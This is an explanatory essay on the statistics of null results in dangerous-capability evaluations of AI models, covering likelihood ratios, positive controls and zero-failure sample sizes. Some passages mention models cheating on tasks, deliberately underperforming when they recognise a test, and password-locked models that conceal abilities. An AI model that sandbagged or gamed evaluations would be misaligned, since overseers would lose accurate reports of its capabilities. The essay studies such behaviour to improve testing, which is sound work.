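# Whether a failed dangerous-capability evaluation is zero evidence that the capability is absent

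## What a failed capability test is, and what "zero" can mean

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. Most of these tests concern chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or AI systems that work for long stretches without human direction. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models run these tests, and so do some governments. When a model scores badly, its developer may cite the result as evidence that the model lacks the capability. Others answer that a failed test shows nothing. They disagree partly about the quality of particular tests, and partly about what makes data count as evidence and what it would mean to have zero evidence, which is an older problem in the philosophy of statistics.

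In this debate, a "failed evaluation" is one in which the model failed at the task, not one in which the test itself broke down. Results published on 1 December 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, include an example of each. AISI tested whether three OpenAI models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra had succeeded eleven times when an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, so that run does not count as a failure by the model.

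Cheating can also make a measurement unreliable. When METR (2026), a research nonprofit, tried to estimate the length of software tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could finish, the estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. A doubtful estimate is a different problem from a clear failure at the task.

### How evaluators test for a dangerous capability

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a dangerous capability as one that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so an impressive skill is not necessarily a dangerous one. The primer separates tests for dangerous capabilities from alignment evaluations, in which researchers examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A model that follows instructions can still be dangerous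 if its user is malicious.

Evaluators usually develop a threat scenario with specialists, then derive tasks from it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several approaches. The quickest is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe to release. Evaluators can also test a single skill that experts regard as the bottleneck in a scenario, such as laboratory technique for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. The most realistic tests simulate a large part of the scenario from end to end, but they are extremely expensive. In cybersecurity, the simulation is often a cyber range. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into chains of attack steps. One range, "The Last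 Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it.

A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators let it try more than once. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. With only one attempt, AISI would probably have recorded a failure.

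The score also depends on elicitation: the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (additional training) and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can look like an inability in the scores. The Frontier Model Forum's list of good practices therefore includes keeping special versions for testing that refuse less often. To compare models over time, AISI limits the computing budget for its narrower suite of cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says this cap understates what frontier models can do. On the ranges, AISI allows 100 million tokens and expects that a larger budget would raise performance further.

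Somebody must then decide how much ability is too much. OpenAI places a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a high-level goal. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that laboratories translate each threshold from a written definition into a test score, with a safety buffer in case weak elicitation has hidden part of the ability.

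Developers run the tests mainly because of these thresholds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks in which reaching a capability threshold leads to safeguards, security measures or a further assessment of risk. Governments also want the results for planning. AISI, which has studied more than 30 frontier systems, aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

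Researchers call it a null result when a test of this kind turns up nothing. Sometimes this means the model never succeeded, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. In studies with human participants, it means people with access to the model did not do distinguishably better than a comparison group without it. CSIS mentions one such laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which researchers found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing a multistage procedure.

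### Three zeros

In the simpler kind of null result, the model scores zero. This score is easily confused with two other things "zero" can mean.

A zero score means that none of the model's recorded attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, attempted Zero Energy several times and solved it in none of those runs. People can accept this result and still disagree about what follows from it.

A model, together with whatever tools it has, has zero capability at a task if it would never succeed, however many attempts it made. For example, a language model on its own has zero capability to produce enriched uranium. CSIS points out that a model may explain enrichment, but it doesn't supply centrifuges or fissile material. We can establish this from the physical requirements, without counting failed attempts.

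Whether a score of zero is also zero evidence depends on how the score relates to the capability. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on attacks against operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April 2026, but the model got stuck on sections that involve ordinary office-type IT, so its zero score was close to zero evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show the model to be bad at such attacks.

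In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not prove that the April version could have solved it, since the two versions differ. But within weeks, the April score was no longer accurate for Mythos Preview.

### Strict and practical absence

An absence claim is a statement that a model lacks a capability. Read strictly, it means that the model's success rate is exactly zero. The practical version is that the success rate is below a stated threshold low enough for the purpose at hand, such as one success per thousand attempts.

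Suppose a model succeeds once in ten thousand attempts on average. The strict claim, that it never succeeds, is false, but the practical claim, that it succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts, is true. Whether the practical claim is reassuring depends on the attacker. Someone who can make only ten attempts has about a 0.1 percent chance of at least one success, while someone who can make ten thousand, and can tell when one has worked, has about a 63 percent chance. A practical claim is therefore hard to assess if it gives no number, or if its number ignores how often an attacker could try.

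A success rate also depends on both the model and the test procedure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If the testers change the elicitation, the scoring rule or the way they sample prompts, the measured rate can change while the model stays the same. A claim that a capability is absent therefore has to specify the elicitation it covers. Kaur distinguishes a low rate of harmful output under a fixed procedure from an inability to produce that output under any elicitation. On Kaur's analysis, a test without a single harmful output can be strong evidence of a low rate if the test is large enough for the rate in question, but it is almost no evidence of inability, however many prompts it uses. The conclusion about inability assumes that capable models produce the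 harmful output only rarely. If they produced it often, such a test would be stronger evidence of inability.

### Evidence, belief and decision

People use the word "evidence" both for what they observe and for how it bears on a question. Vieland and Seok (2023), in *Absolutely Zero Evidence*, separate the two usages and adopt the second, in which evidence is a relationship between data and hypotheses, within some statistical model of how the data arose. The log of a failed attack on "Cooling Tower" is data, and what it is evidence for depends on the hypothesis. It bears quite strongly on whether that version of Mythos Preview could finish the range under the test conditions, and hardly at all on whether that version could manipulate an industrial controller.

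Evidence in this sense is also distinct from belief, so two people can agree on how strong a test result is and still disagree about whether the model has the capability. Kaur expresses belief as odds, and the effect of a test result as a factor that multiplies them. If a result favours absence by a factor of 5, a reviewer who began with even odds ends at 5 to 1 in favour of absence. A more suspicious colleague who began at 1 to 20 ends at 1 to 4 and still thinks the capability is probably there.

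A developer's response to a test result depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may send more models for further assessment than the results call for, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. Before the release of its Astra model, OpenAI wrote that preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. "Cannot rule out" describes where a company has placed the burden of proof. Another company could agree on what the same results indicate and still require more evidence before acting.

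### Four tosses of a coin

Statisticians have several ways to express evidence as a number. Vieland and Seok call any such number an evidence statistic and illustrate the idea with coin tosses. A smaller version of their example shows how the main statistics work. Someone tosses a coin four times and gets four tails. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and a rival is that it lands heads only a quarter of the time.

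The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. If the coin is fair, the probability of four tails is (1/2)⁴, or about 0.06. If the chance of heads is a quarter, it is (3/4)⁴, or about 0.32. The likelihood ratio is one of these numbers divided by the other. Dividing the biased coin's number by the fair coin's gives about 5.1, so four tails are about five times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one.

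In a capability test, a success corresponds to heads. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the capability is absent, divided by the probability of the same result if the capability is present. A ratio above 1 favours absence, a ratio below 1 favours presence, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither. Some writers invert the ratio. Kaur puts the hypothesis of elevated risk on top, so small values count towards safety. Writers commonly take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio and call the result bits of evidence. The coin example gives about 2.3 bits, and a ratio of 1 gives zero bits.

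A hypothesis is often vaguer than "heads a quarter of the time". "Biased towards tails", for example, covers many possible values, and a Bayes factor averages over them with stated weights. Suppose the only possible biased coins are the one above and a trick coin with tails on both sides. The trick coin was certain to give four tails, so its ratio against the fair coin is 16. With equal weights, the Bayes factor is the average of 16 and the other coin's 5.1, about 10.5. If the trick coin gets a weight of only one tenth, the Bayes factor for the same four tosses falls to about 6.2.

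A p-value directly involves only one hypothesis. Here it is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as extreme as the actual one, where fewer heads counts as more extreme. The actual result, four tails, has the fewest heads possible, so the p-value is the probability of that result alone, 1/16, or about 0.06. It is not the probability that the coin is fair. Vieland and Seok observe that researchers routinely treat a small p-value as strong evidence against the hypothesis under test, which is called the null hypothesis (a different sense of "null" from the one in "null result"). They question whether the p-value, or any of the other numbers, measures evidence on a proper scale with a meaningful zero.

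### Fifty attempts and no success

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 50 times and fails every time. Suppose also that the attempts are independent (the outcome of one doesn't influence the others), that each has the same chance of success, θ, and that the evaluators score every attempt correctly. The probability of 50 failures is then (1 − θ)⁵⁰.

Real tests can depart from this simple case. Kaur considers a model that infers it is being tested and adopts a single strategy, such as deliberate underperformance, for the whole evaluation. All 50 results would then reflect one choice, so it would be a mistake to count them as 50 separate pieces of information. The simple case is still the right place to begin, because people disagree even about that.

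One intuitive answer is that the 50 failures show nothing. A model with a success rate of one in ten thousand would fail all 50 attempts 99.5 percent of the time, and the next attempt, or a better prompt, might work. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that negative results from simulated attacks may reflect the limits of the experiment rather than those of the model.

The other view is that failed tests provide some evidence. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail 50 times in a row in only about one in 200 such evaluations, so anyone who suspected a success rate that high now has a reason to doubt it. Kaur defends this view against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, and argues that it is more useful to ask which claims a given test can support.

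The claim that the 50 failures show nothing is ambiguous. It could mean that they do not prove the capability absent, that they leave the odds exactly where they were, or that the evaluation produced no relevant information. Both sides can accept the first reading, since 50 failures do not prove a success rate of exactly zero. They disagree about the other two, which may not be equivalent.

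## Whether failing a test can count as evidence that the capability is absent

People who think a failed evaluation shows nothing often cite the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, applies it to capability tests in its textbook, which says that an evaluation can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot conclusively prove that the model lacks one. Both sides accept that a failure is not proof of absence. Whether it is evidence is a separate question, and the slogan's history in medicine helps to distinguish the two.

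### What the slogan means in medicine

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) objected to how researchers read clinical trials. By convention, a difference between two treatments is "not significant" if its p-value is above 0.05. Researchers often called a trial with such a result "negative", as if it had shown that the treatments were equally good, when usually the trial was too small to tell.

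One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with an injection procedure called sclerotherapy for treating bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had suggested that the researchers needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled only 100. With so few patients, the trial had a 5 percent chance of a significant result even if a clinically worthwhile difference existed. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95 percent confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

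A test at the 0.05 level also has about a 5 percent chance of a significant result when there is no difference. So the octreotide trial was about equally likely to come out "not significant" whether or not the worthwhile difference existed, and that result was almost no evidence either way. The patients' data still had some value, because the confidence interval counted against differences larger than 20 points.

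Misreading such trials can delay a useful treatment. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five found a statistically significant effect, and doctors took a long time to appreciate the value of the main drug, streptokinase. When other researchers combined the trials, they found that treatment reduced deaths by 22 percent.

AI evaluators can make the same mistake. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) reanalysed published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results came from tests too small to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

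A null result can still count as evidence that a capability is absent. Altman and Bland warn against treating a weak test as if it were a strong one. They accept that nobody can prove the absence of a relation, but they recommend that researchers look for evidence against a suspected link when the stakes are high enough. They also advise readers who hear that there is "no evidence" to ask whether anyone has collected any data.

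### Why a failure must count if a success would

Taken literally, the slogan conflicts with a simple theorem. Econlib, an economics website, quotes a short version by the AI and rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concludes that in probability theory "absence of evidence is always evidence of absence".

Let C be the statement that the model has the capability, and let P(C) be the probability a reviewer gives it before the test. If the test can end only in success or failure, then

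P(C) = P(success) × P(C | success) + P(failure) × P(C | failure),

where P(C | success) is the probability of the capability given a success. P(success) and P(failure) add up to 1, so P(C) is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities. A weighted average of two different numbers lies between them, as long as both weights are above zero. If a success would raise the probability of the capability, P(C | success) is above P(C), so P(C | failure) has to be below it. That completes the proof.

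For example, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the model has the capability and a 20 percent chance that it will succeed on the test. A success would raise her estimate that it has the capability to 90 percent. Under the equation, a failure must then lower that estimate to 15 percent, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. She can't consistently say that a success would raise her estimate but a failure would leave it unchanged.

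The drop can be very small, though. If she had expected a success with a probability of only 1 percent, and a success would have raised her estimate to 90 percent, a failure would lower the estimate from 30 to about 29.4 percent. The slogan may sound right because its error in cases like this is so small.

The theorem also requires that the test was completed. An interrupted run, such as GPT-6 Astra's twelfth on Zero Energy, is a third outcome besides passing and failing, and the proof does not show that it lowers the probability of the capability.

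### The likelihood ratio of one failed evaluation

The theorem shows which way a failure moves the probability, but a reviewer also needs to know how far. That depends on the test's detection probability, q1, which is the chance of a positive result if the capability is present, and its false-alarm probability, q0, which is the chance of a positive result if the capability is absent.

If the capability is absent, the evaluation comes out negative with probability 1 − q0. If it is present, the evaluation comes out negative with probability 1 − q1. The likelihood ratio of a failure is therefore

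(1 − q0) / (1 − q1).

Both probabilities apply to the whole evaluation, including the rule evaluators use to call the overall result positive. Kaur warns against counting parts of an evaluation as separate trials. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer, this is one trial. Independent repetitions of the evaluation do strengthen the evidence.

Subtracting 1 from the ratio gives (q1 − q0) / (1 − q1). So if q1 is below 1, the ratio is above 1 exactly when q1 is larger than q0, and the failure is then evidence that the capability is absent. The ratio is 1 only if q1 equals q0. If the test has no false alarms, q0 is zero, so a failure is zero evidence only if q1 is also zero, meaning the test could never detect the capability. If the test detects every capable model and an incapable one can still fail it, a failure proves that the capability is absent.

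The table shows illustrative cases. The last column gives a reviewer's probability that the capability is present after a failed test, starting from 50 percent.

| q1 | q0 | Likelihood ratio | Bits of evidence for absence | Probability of the capability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.07 | 48.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
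| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.89 | −0.17 | 53% |

With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, a failure is nine times as probable without the capability as with it, so a single evaluation gives substantial evidence of absence. With q1 = 0.05 and q0 = 0, the test misses 95 percent of capable models, so a failure is very weak evidence of absence. A success on the same test would be conclusive, because an incapable model never passes. CeSIA's asymmetry between proving presence and proving absence is most extreme in this second case.

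If 90 percent of models with a capability pass a test, and 90 percent of models without it also pass, then neither a pass nor a failure is evidence about the capability. This is easy to overlook because a test that 90 percent of capable models pass looks like a good one. For example, models might pass a multiple-choice quiz about laboratory methods equally often whether or not they can guide a novice through the actual procedure. Kaur uses the same figures to argue that a high success rate in red-teaming doesn't make a procedure informative, since the procedure may succeed equally often against safe and unsafe models.

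When q1 is below q0, a failure is evidence that the capability is present. This could happen if capable models recognise the test and deliberately underperform, while incapable models perform as well as they can and sometimes produce a fluent wrong answer that the grader accepts. The theorem still holds, because a success on such a test would lower the probability that the capability is present.

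### Sober's fossils and a fishing net

In 2009, the philosopher Elliott Sober used the law of likelihood to examine the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Under this law, an observation favours whichever of two hypotheses made it more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. Sober's main example is a search for fossils. A fossil with a form between those of two living species is more likely to turn up if the species share an ancestor than if their ancestry is separate. Finding one therefore favours common ancestry, and searching without finding one favours separate ancestry, at least a little. Sober concludes that the slogan is false as it stands, and suggests reading it charitably as the claim that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence.

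Sober uses an example from the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington to show how an observation can be no evidence at all. Someone fishes in a lake with a net, and every fish in the catch is more than 10 inches long. The holes in the net are so wide that smaller fish always escape. If the net fills up either way, the catch will be the same whether all the fish in the lake are that long or only half of them are. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and the catch does not favour either hypothesis.

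The net is a test with q1 = q0 = 0 for small fish. The same is true of a test of a model's skill at attacking industrial controllers if the evaluator gives the model no way to connect to one. The model will fail whatever its skill. The score alone doesn't reveal this problem, so someone has to inspect the test itself.

Sober adds that we should use the most detailed description of a failure we have, because when we fail to observe one thing, we usually observe something else. The bare fact that a model failed a 32-step attack may favour absence. But if the log shows that the model completed 31 steps quickly and then ran out of its token budget, this could favour the view that it would succeed with a larger budget. The theorem applies when all we know is that the model failed, and it doesn't guarantee that every kind of failure favours absence.

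### Strevens's reply

In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2008) accepts Sober's mathematics but doubts that people who repeat the slogan mean that absence of evidence is very weak evidence of absence. He interprets them as meaning that it is not *objective* evidence of absence. Evidence is objective in this sense to the extent that informed people agree on the likelihood ratio.

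When an expedition fails to find the fossil of a proposed intermediate form, scientists agree that this counts against the form having existed, but they may disagree about how much. They agree that the expedition could not have found the fossil if the form never existed. The chance of missing it if the form did exist depends on where the animals lived, how often their bodies fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and scientists can reasonably disagree about all of these.

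A successful search doesn't have this problem, because a fossil shows that the form existed, however unlikely the find was. Strevens argues that the asymmetry can also arise for the question of common ancestry, where a find is not conclusive. In a simplified version of his argument, common ancestry guarantees that one particular form existed, while separate ancestry gives it a 20 percent chance of having existed. Let d be the probability that the expedition finds a fossil of the form if it existed, and assume d is the same under both hypotheses.

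A find then favours common ancestry by a ratio of d / 0.2d, which is 5 whatever the value of d. If the expedition finds nothing, the ratio in favour of separate ancestry is (1 − 0.2d) / (1 − d), which is about 1.008 when d is 0.01 and 8.2 when d is 0.9. Two scientists who disagree about d will therefore agree on how strongly a find favours common ancestry, but they can disagree widely about how strongly finding nothing favours separate ancestry.

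Strevens goes further, arguing that agreement on the direction of the evidence is worthless without agreement on its size. After an unsuccessful search, we wouldn't know whether to conclude that the form probably never existed or that nobody had looked hard enough. This seems too strong, because reviewers who disagree about a test's detection probability can still agree that a failure favours absence by a factor of at least 2, provided they all put that probability at 0.5 or more and there are no false alarms. Strevens is also interpreting the slogan, not defending it, and concedes that it may go too far. Taken seriously, the slogan implies that fruitless searching is never scientific evidence against a thing's existence unless the search covers every place it could be.

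Matthew Brewer, a philosopher who studies the historical sciences, raises a different objection to the probabilistic account in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* He notes that researchers who study the distant past often treat missing evidence as evidence of absence even when they had little expectation of finding any. He argues that this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating their other assumptions, such as how well the relevant traces survive. This doesn't refute the probabilistic account, because the likelihood ratio already allows an unpromising search to provide weak evidence. But his proposal fits capability testing well, because an evaluator who provisionally reads a failure as absence has a reason to check whether the elicitation was good enough.

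### Zero evidence and unknown evidence

The sentence "this failed test is no evidence" can describe two different situations. In one, we know that the test could not have caught the capability. For example, the evaluators might discover that the model's tools were disconnected throughout, so q1 and q0 were both zero. We then know that the likelihood ratio is 1.

In the other case, nobody has measured q1. With no false alarms, the ratio is 1 / (1 − q1), which can be anything from 1 upwards. If q1 is 0.5 the ratio is 2, and if q1 is 0.99 it is 100. The failure may therefore be strong evidence, but nobody can tell whether it is. If q0 is unknown as well, we don't know whether the failure is evidence for or against the capability, because q1 might be smaller than q0.

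A reviewer can still put a number on such a result by averaging over her uncertainty. Suppose there are no false alarms, and she thinks q1 is 0.9 if the elicitation is sound and 0 if it is broken. If she considers these equally likely, her overall detection probability is 0.45 and the ratio is about 1.8. A colleague who is 90 percent sure that the elicitation is broken gets a detection probability of 0.09 and a ratio of about 1.1. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only because the two reviewers have different opinions of the test. This is what Strevens means by subjective evidence.

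The practical difference is that evaluators can resolve an unknown with more work. If they later measure q1 and find that it is high, an old failure is good evidence, even if nobody has retested the original model. If they find that q1 equals q0, the old failure is no evidence at all. Treating a failure as zero evidence before anyone has measured q1 would remove the reason to measure it, while treating it as strong evidence would reward a developer for never checking.

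### Measuring the detection probability with a positive control

AI evaluators can estimate how often a test detects a capability by running it on a positive control, a model known to have that capability. They use the same prompts, tools, budget and scoring as for the model they are evaluating, and count how often the result is positive. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the detection rate, and that without it nobody can tell how strongly a null result suggests the capability is absent.

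Suppose the control passes 18 of 20 independent runs of the evaluation. The estimate of q1 is then 0.9, so if there are no false alarms, a failure by the target model has a likelihood ratio of 10. But with only 20 runs, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for q1 is about 0.68 to 0.99, which gives likelihood ratios from about 3 to 80. This range is wide because the ratio depends on how often the test misses a capable model, and the control failed only two runs.

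A later model can serve as a control for an earlier one. GPT-6 Astra's successes on Zero Energy show that the simulated network was solvable, so an impossible task does not explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there. If both models worked under the same conditions, Astra's success rate also gives an estimate of q1 for models as able as Astra, but a much poorer one for models that could only just break in.

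Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place AI systems on a single scale of danger and assume that tests never overstate a system's level. The chance of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−A), where A is the tests' total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level. Suppose the sensitivity is 3 per unit everywhere. A control one unit above the threshold has a detection probability of 0.95, which suggests that a failure favours absence by a factor of 20. For a system only a tenth of a unit above the threshold, the detection probability is 0.26 and the factor is 1.35. An evaluator who applied the control's factor to such a system would greatly overstate the evidence that it is below the threshold.

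Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem in studies of whether a new drug disturbs heart rhythm. The international guideline ICH E14 recommended a positive control that lengthens the heartbeat's QT interval by about 5 milliseconds. That is close to the smallest effect that worries regulators, so a study that detects the control should also detect a drug of borderline concern. The revised guideline allows researchers to omit the control if they test the drug at concentrations above those patients would normally reach, as *Can Bias Evaluation Provide Protection Against False-Negative Results in QT Studies* (2016) explains. A rough counterpart in AI would be to give the model better tools and a larger budget than a likely attacker could provide.

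A study can pass its positive controls and still have almost no chance of detecting the effect it is testing for. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes this in research on bodily responses to sound. The researchers checked their measurements against known effects in each participant, and the controls passed. They then calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to detect the effect they were looking for at any plausible size. They recommend reporting such a calculation alongside the controls.

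A control may also differ from the target in how its ability is hidden. Researchers can make a control by training a model to conceal something it can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, the models show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Evaluators who don't use the password can measure how often their methods recover the ability. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built a more resistant control and found that prompting recovered its hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, while only fine-tuning worked on a coding task. A detection probability measured with one control and one task may therefore be badly wrong for another. It can be too low as well as too high, because an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden may be harder to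 bring out than one that a model has never had occasion to use.

Deliberate underperformance, which Kaur raises as a problem for counting attempts, also undermines controls. If the control always tries its best and the target does not, the control's pass rate will overstate q1 for the target. Running the control more times would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

Evaluators need to check for false alarms separately, ideally with a model known to lack the capability. Kaur considers the false-alarm rate, q0, harder to estimate than q1, but an upper limit on it is enough for a cautious calculation. If q1 is 0.9 and evaluators can show that q0 is at most 0.2, a failure favours absence by a factor of at least 8.

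## How much evidence a run of zero successes provides

Evaluators can run a positive control to measure how often a test detects a capable model. When the test consists of repeated attempts at one task, they can also choose a success rate that would worry them and calculate the probability that a model with that rate would fail every attempt. The example here is a run of 50 failed attempts, assuming as before that the attempts are independent, equally likely to succeed and correctly scored.

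### Strict absence against a stated success rate

A model that strictly lacks the capability fails all n attempts with probability 1. A model with success rate p fails them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of n straight failures is therefore

1 / (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is the earlier formula for a single evaluation, with no false alarms and a detection probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A run of 50 failures is about 194 times as likely if the model can't do the task as it is if the model succeeds 10 percent of the time. The ratio falls to 1.65 for a success rate of 1 percent and 1.05 for a rate of 0.1 percent. In bits of evidence, these ratios are 7.6, 0.72 and 0.07. Fifty failures are therefore strong evidence against a 10 percent success rate but almost no evidence against a 0.1 percent rate.

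When p is small, the ratio is close to e^(np), where np is the number of successes to expect from a model with that rate. Seeing no successes is very weak evidence of absence if the expected number is a twentieth, but favours absence by a factor of about 20 if it is three. More attempts always strengthen the evidence against a fixed nonzero rate, but no number of attempts strongly favours strict absence over every possible nonzero rate. After a million failures, the ratio against a success rate of one in a hundred million is only about 1.01.

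### The upper bound and the rule of three

Evaluators who have no particular rate in mind can instead work out which success rates the 50 failures make implausible. The conventional cutoff is the rate at which 50 failures would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)⁵⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8 percent. This is the 95 percent upper confidence bound, and *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives its general form as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted error rate. The likelihood ratio for strict absence over a success rate at this bound is 1/0.05, or 20. The evidence for strict absence over any lower success rate is weaker.

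The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, or 6 percent for 50 attempts. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) note in *The First Positive* that it matches the exact bound to the nearest percentage point when n is above 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urge surgeons to remember the rule when they read about an operation with no complications so far. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) write that after no events in n patients, three events in the next n would still be quite possible.

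A small evaluation can't rule out a substantial success rate, even if every attempt fails. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at "The Last Ones". Had all ten failed, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate would have been 26 percent.

The probability that the true rate is below the 95 percent bound depends on what we believed beforehand, so it need not be 95 percent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients. A new agent caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's risk. But if we expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95 percent sure beforehand that its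 risk was below 0.75 percent, then after seeing the same data we should be 95 percent sure that it is below 0.11 percent.

Even someone who claims no prior knowledge of a rate has to choose among several standard ways to represent that ignorance, and Winkler and colleagues found that these give different results when the number of events is zero. After zero events in ten trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate can be anywhere from almost zero to 24 percent, depending on the method.

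A high bound is not always the cautious choice either. A screening programme had tested about 13,000 newborns without a false positive when the daughter of one of the authors, Smith, tested positive for a rare disorder. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8 percent chance of having it. The authors' best estimate of the rate, which was lower, gave 5.3 percent. Similarly, if a new model passes a capability test that no incapable model has ever passed, a reviewer who assumes the highest plausible false-positive rate will understate the danger. If the model fails, the same assumption is cautious, because a higher false-positive rate makes a failure weaker evidence that the capability is absent.

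### How many attempts a claim needs

A safety claim usually concerns a low rate rather than a rate of exactly zero. Kaur therefore compares an elevated rate p with an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. A success in Kaur's setting is a harmful output, and a result with none is a clean sheet. With Kaur's ratio turned over so that large values favour the lower rate, n clean trials give [(1 − rp)/(1 − p)]ⁿ. To reach a ratio of K, evaluators need

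n ≥ ln K / ln[(1 − rp)/(1 − p)], which is roughly ln K / [p(1 − r)].

The table gives Kaur's sample sizes for r = 0.5 and the number of trials needed to make zero successes unlikely at the elevated rate.

| What the clean sheet should achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 2 for the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Under 5% chance of a clean sheet at rate p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
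| Ratio of 10 for the lower rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Ratio of 100 for the lower rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

It takes only about half as many failed trials to favour strict absence over a success rate of p as it takes to favour a rate of p/2 over p by the same factor. If p is 1 percent, for example, 230 failures with no successes favour strict absence by a factor of ten.

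Kaur calculates the required ratio by dividing the harm of releasing an unsafe model by the harm of an unnecessary delay, then multiplying by the prior odds that the model is unsafe. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as harmful as a delay, and starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 100. If the regulator starts from odds of 10 to 1 that the model is unsafe, the required ratio rises to 1,000.

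Engineers use the same arithmetic to certify products that have passed every test. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues applied it to software that estimates customers' ages for shops in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (2024). To be 95 percent confident that the software passes fewer than 5 percent of minors as adults, they needed 59 correct results in a row, which they rounded to 60. For a limit of 0.2 percent, they used 1,500. They treat these figures as a rule of thumb because the formula wrongly assumes that all faces are equally hard to judge.

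Kaur compared the requirements with eight published test suites, using assumed rather than measured harm rates. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for a factor of ten at a harm rate of 1 percent. At 0.01 percent, a run with no harmful outputs supports little more than an upper bound of 0.57 percent, or one harmful output in 174. Comparing two models takes far more data than bounding the harm rate of one. Evaluators need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent.

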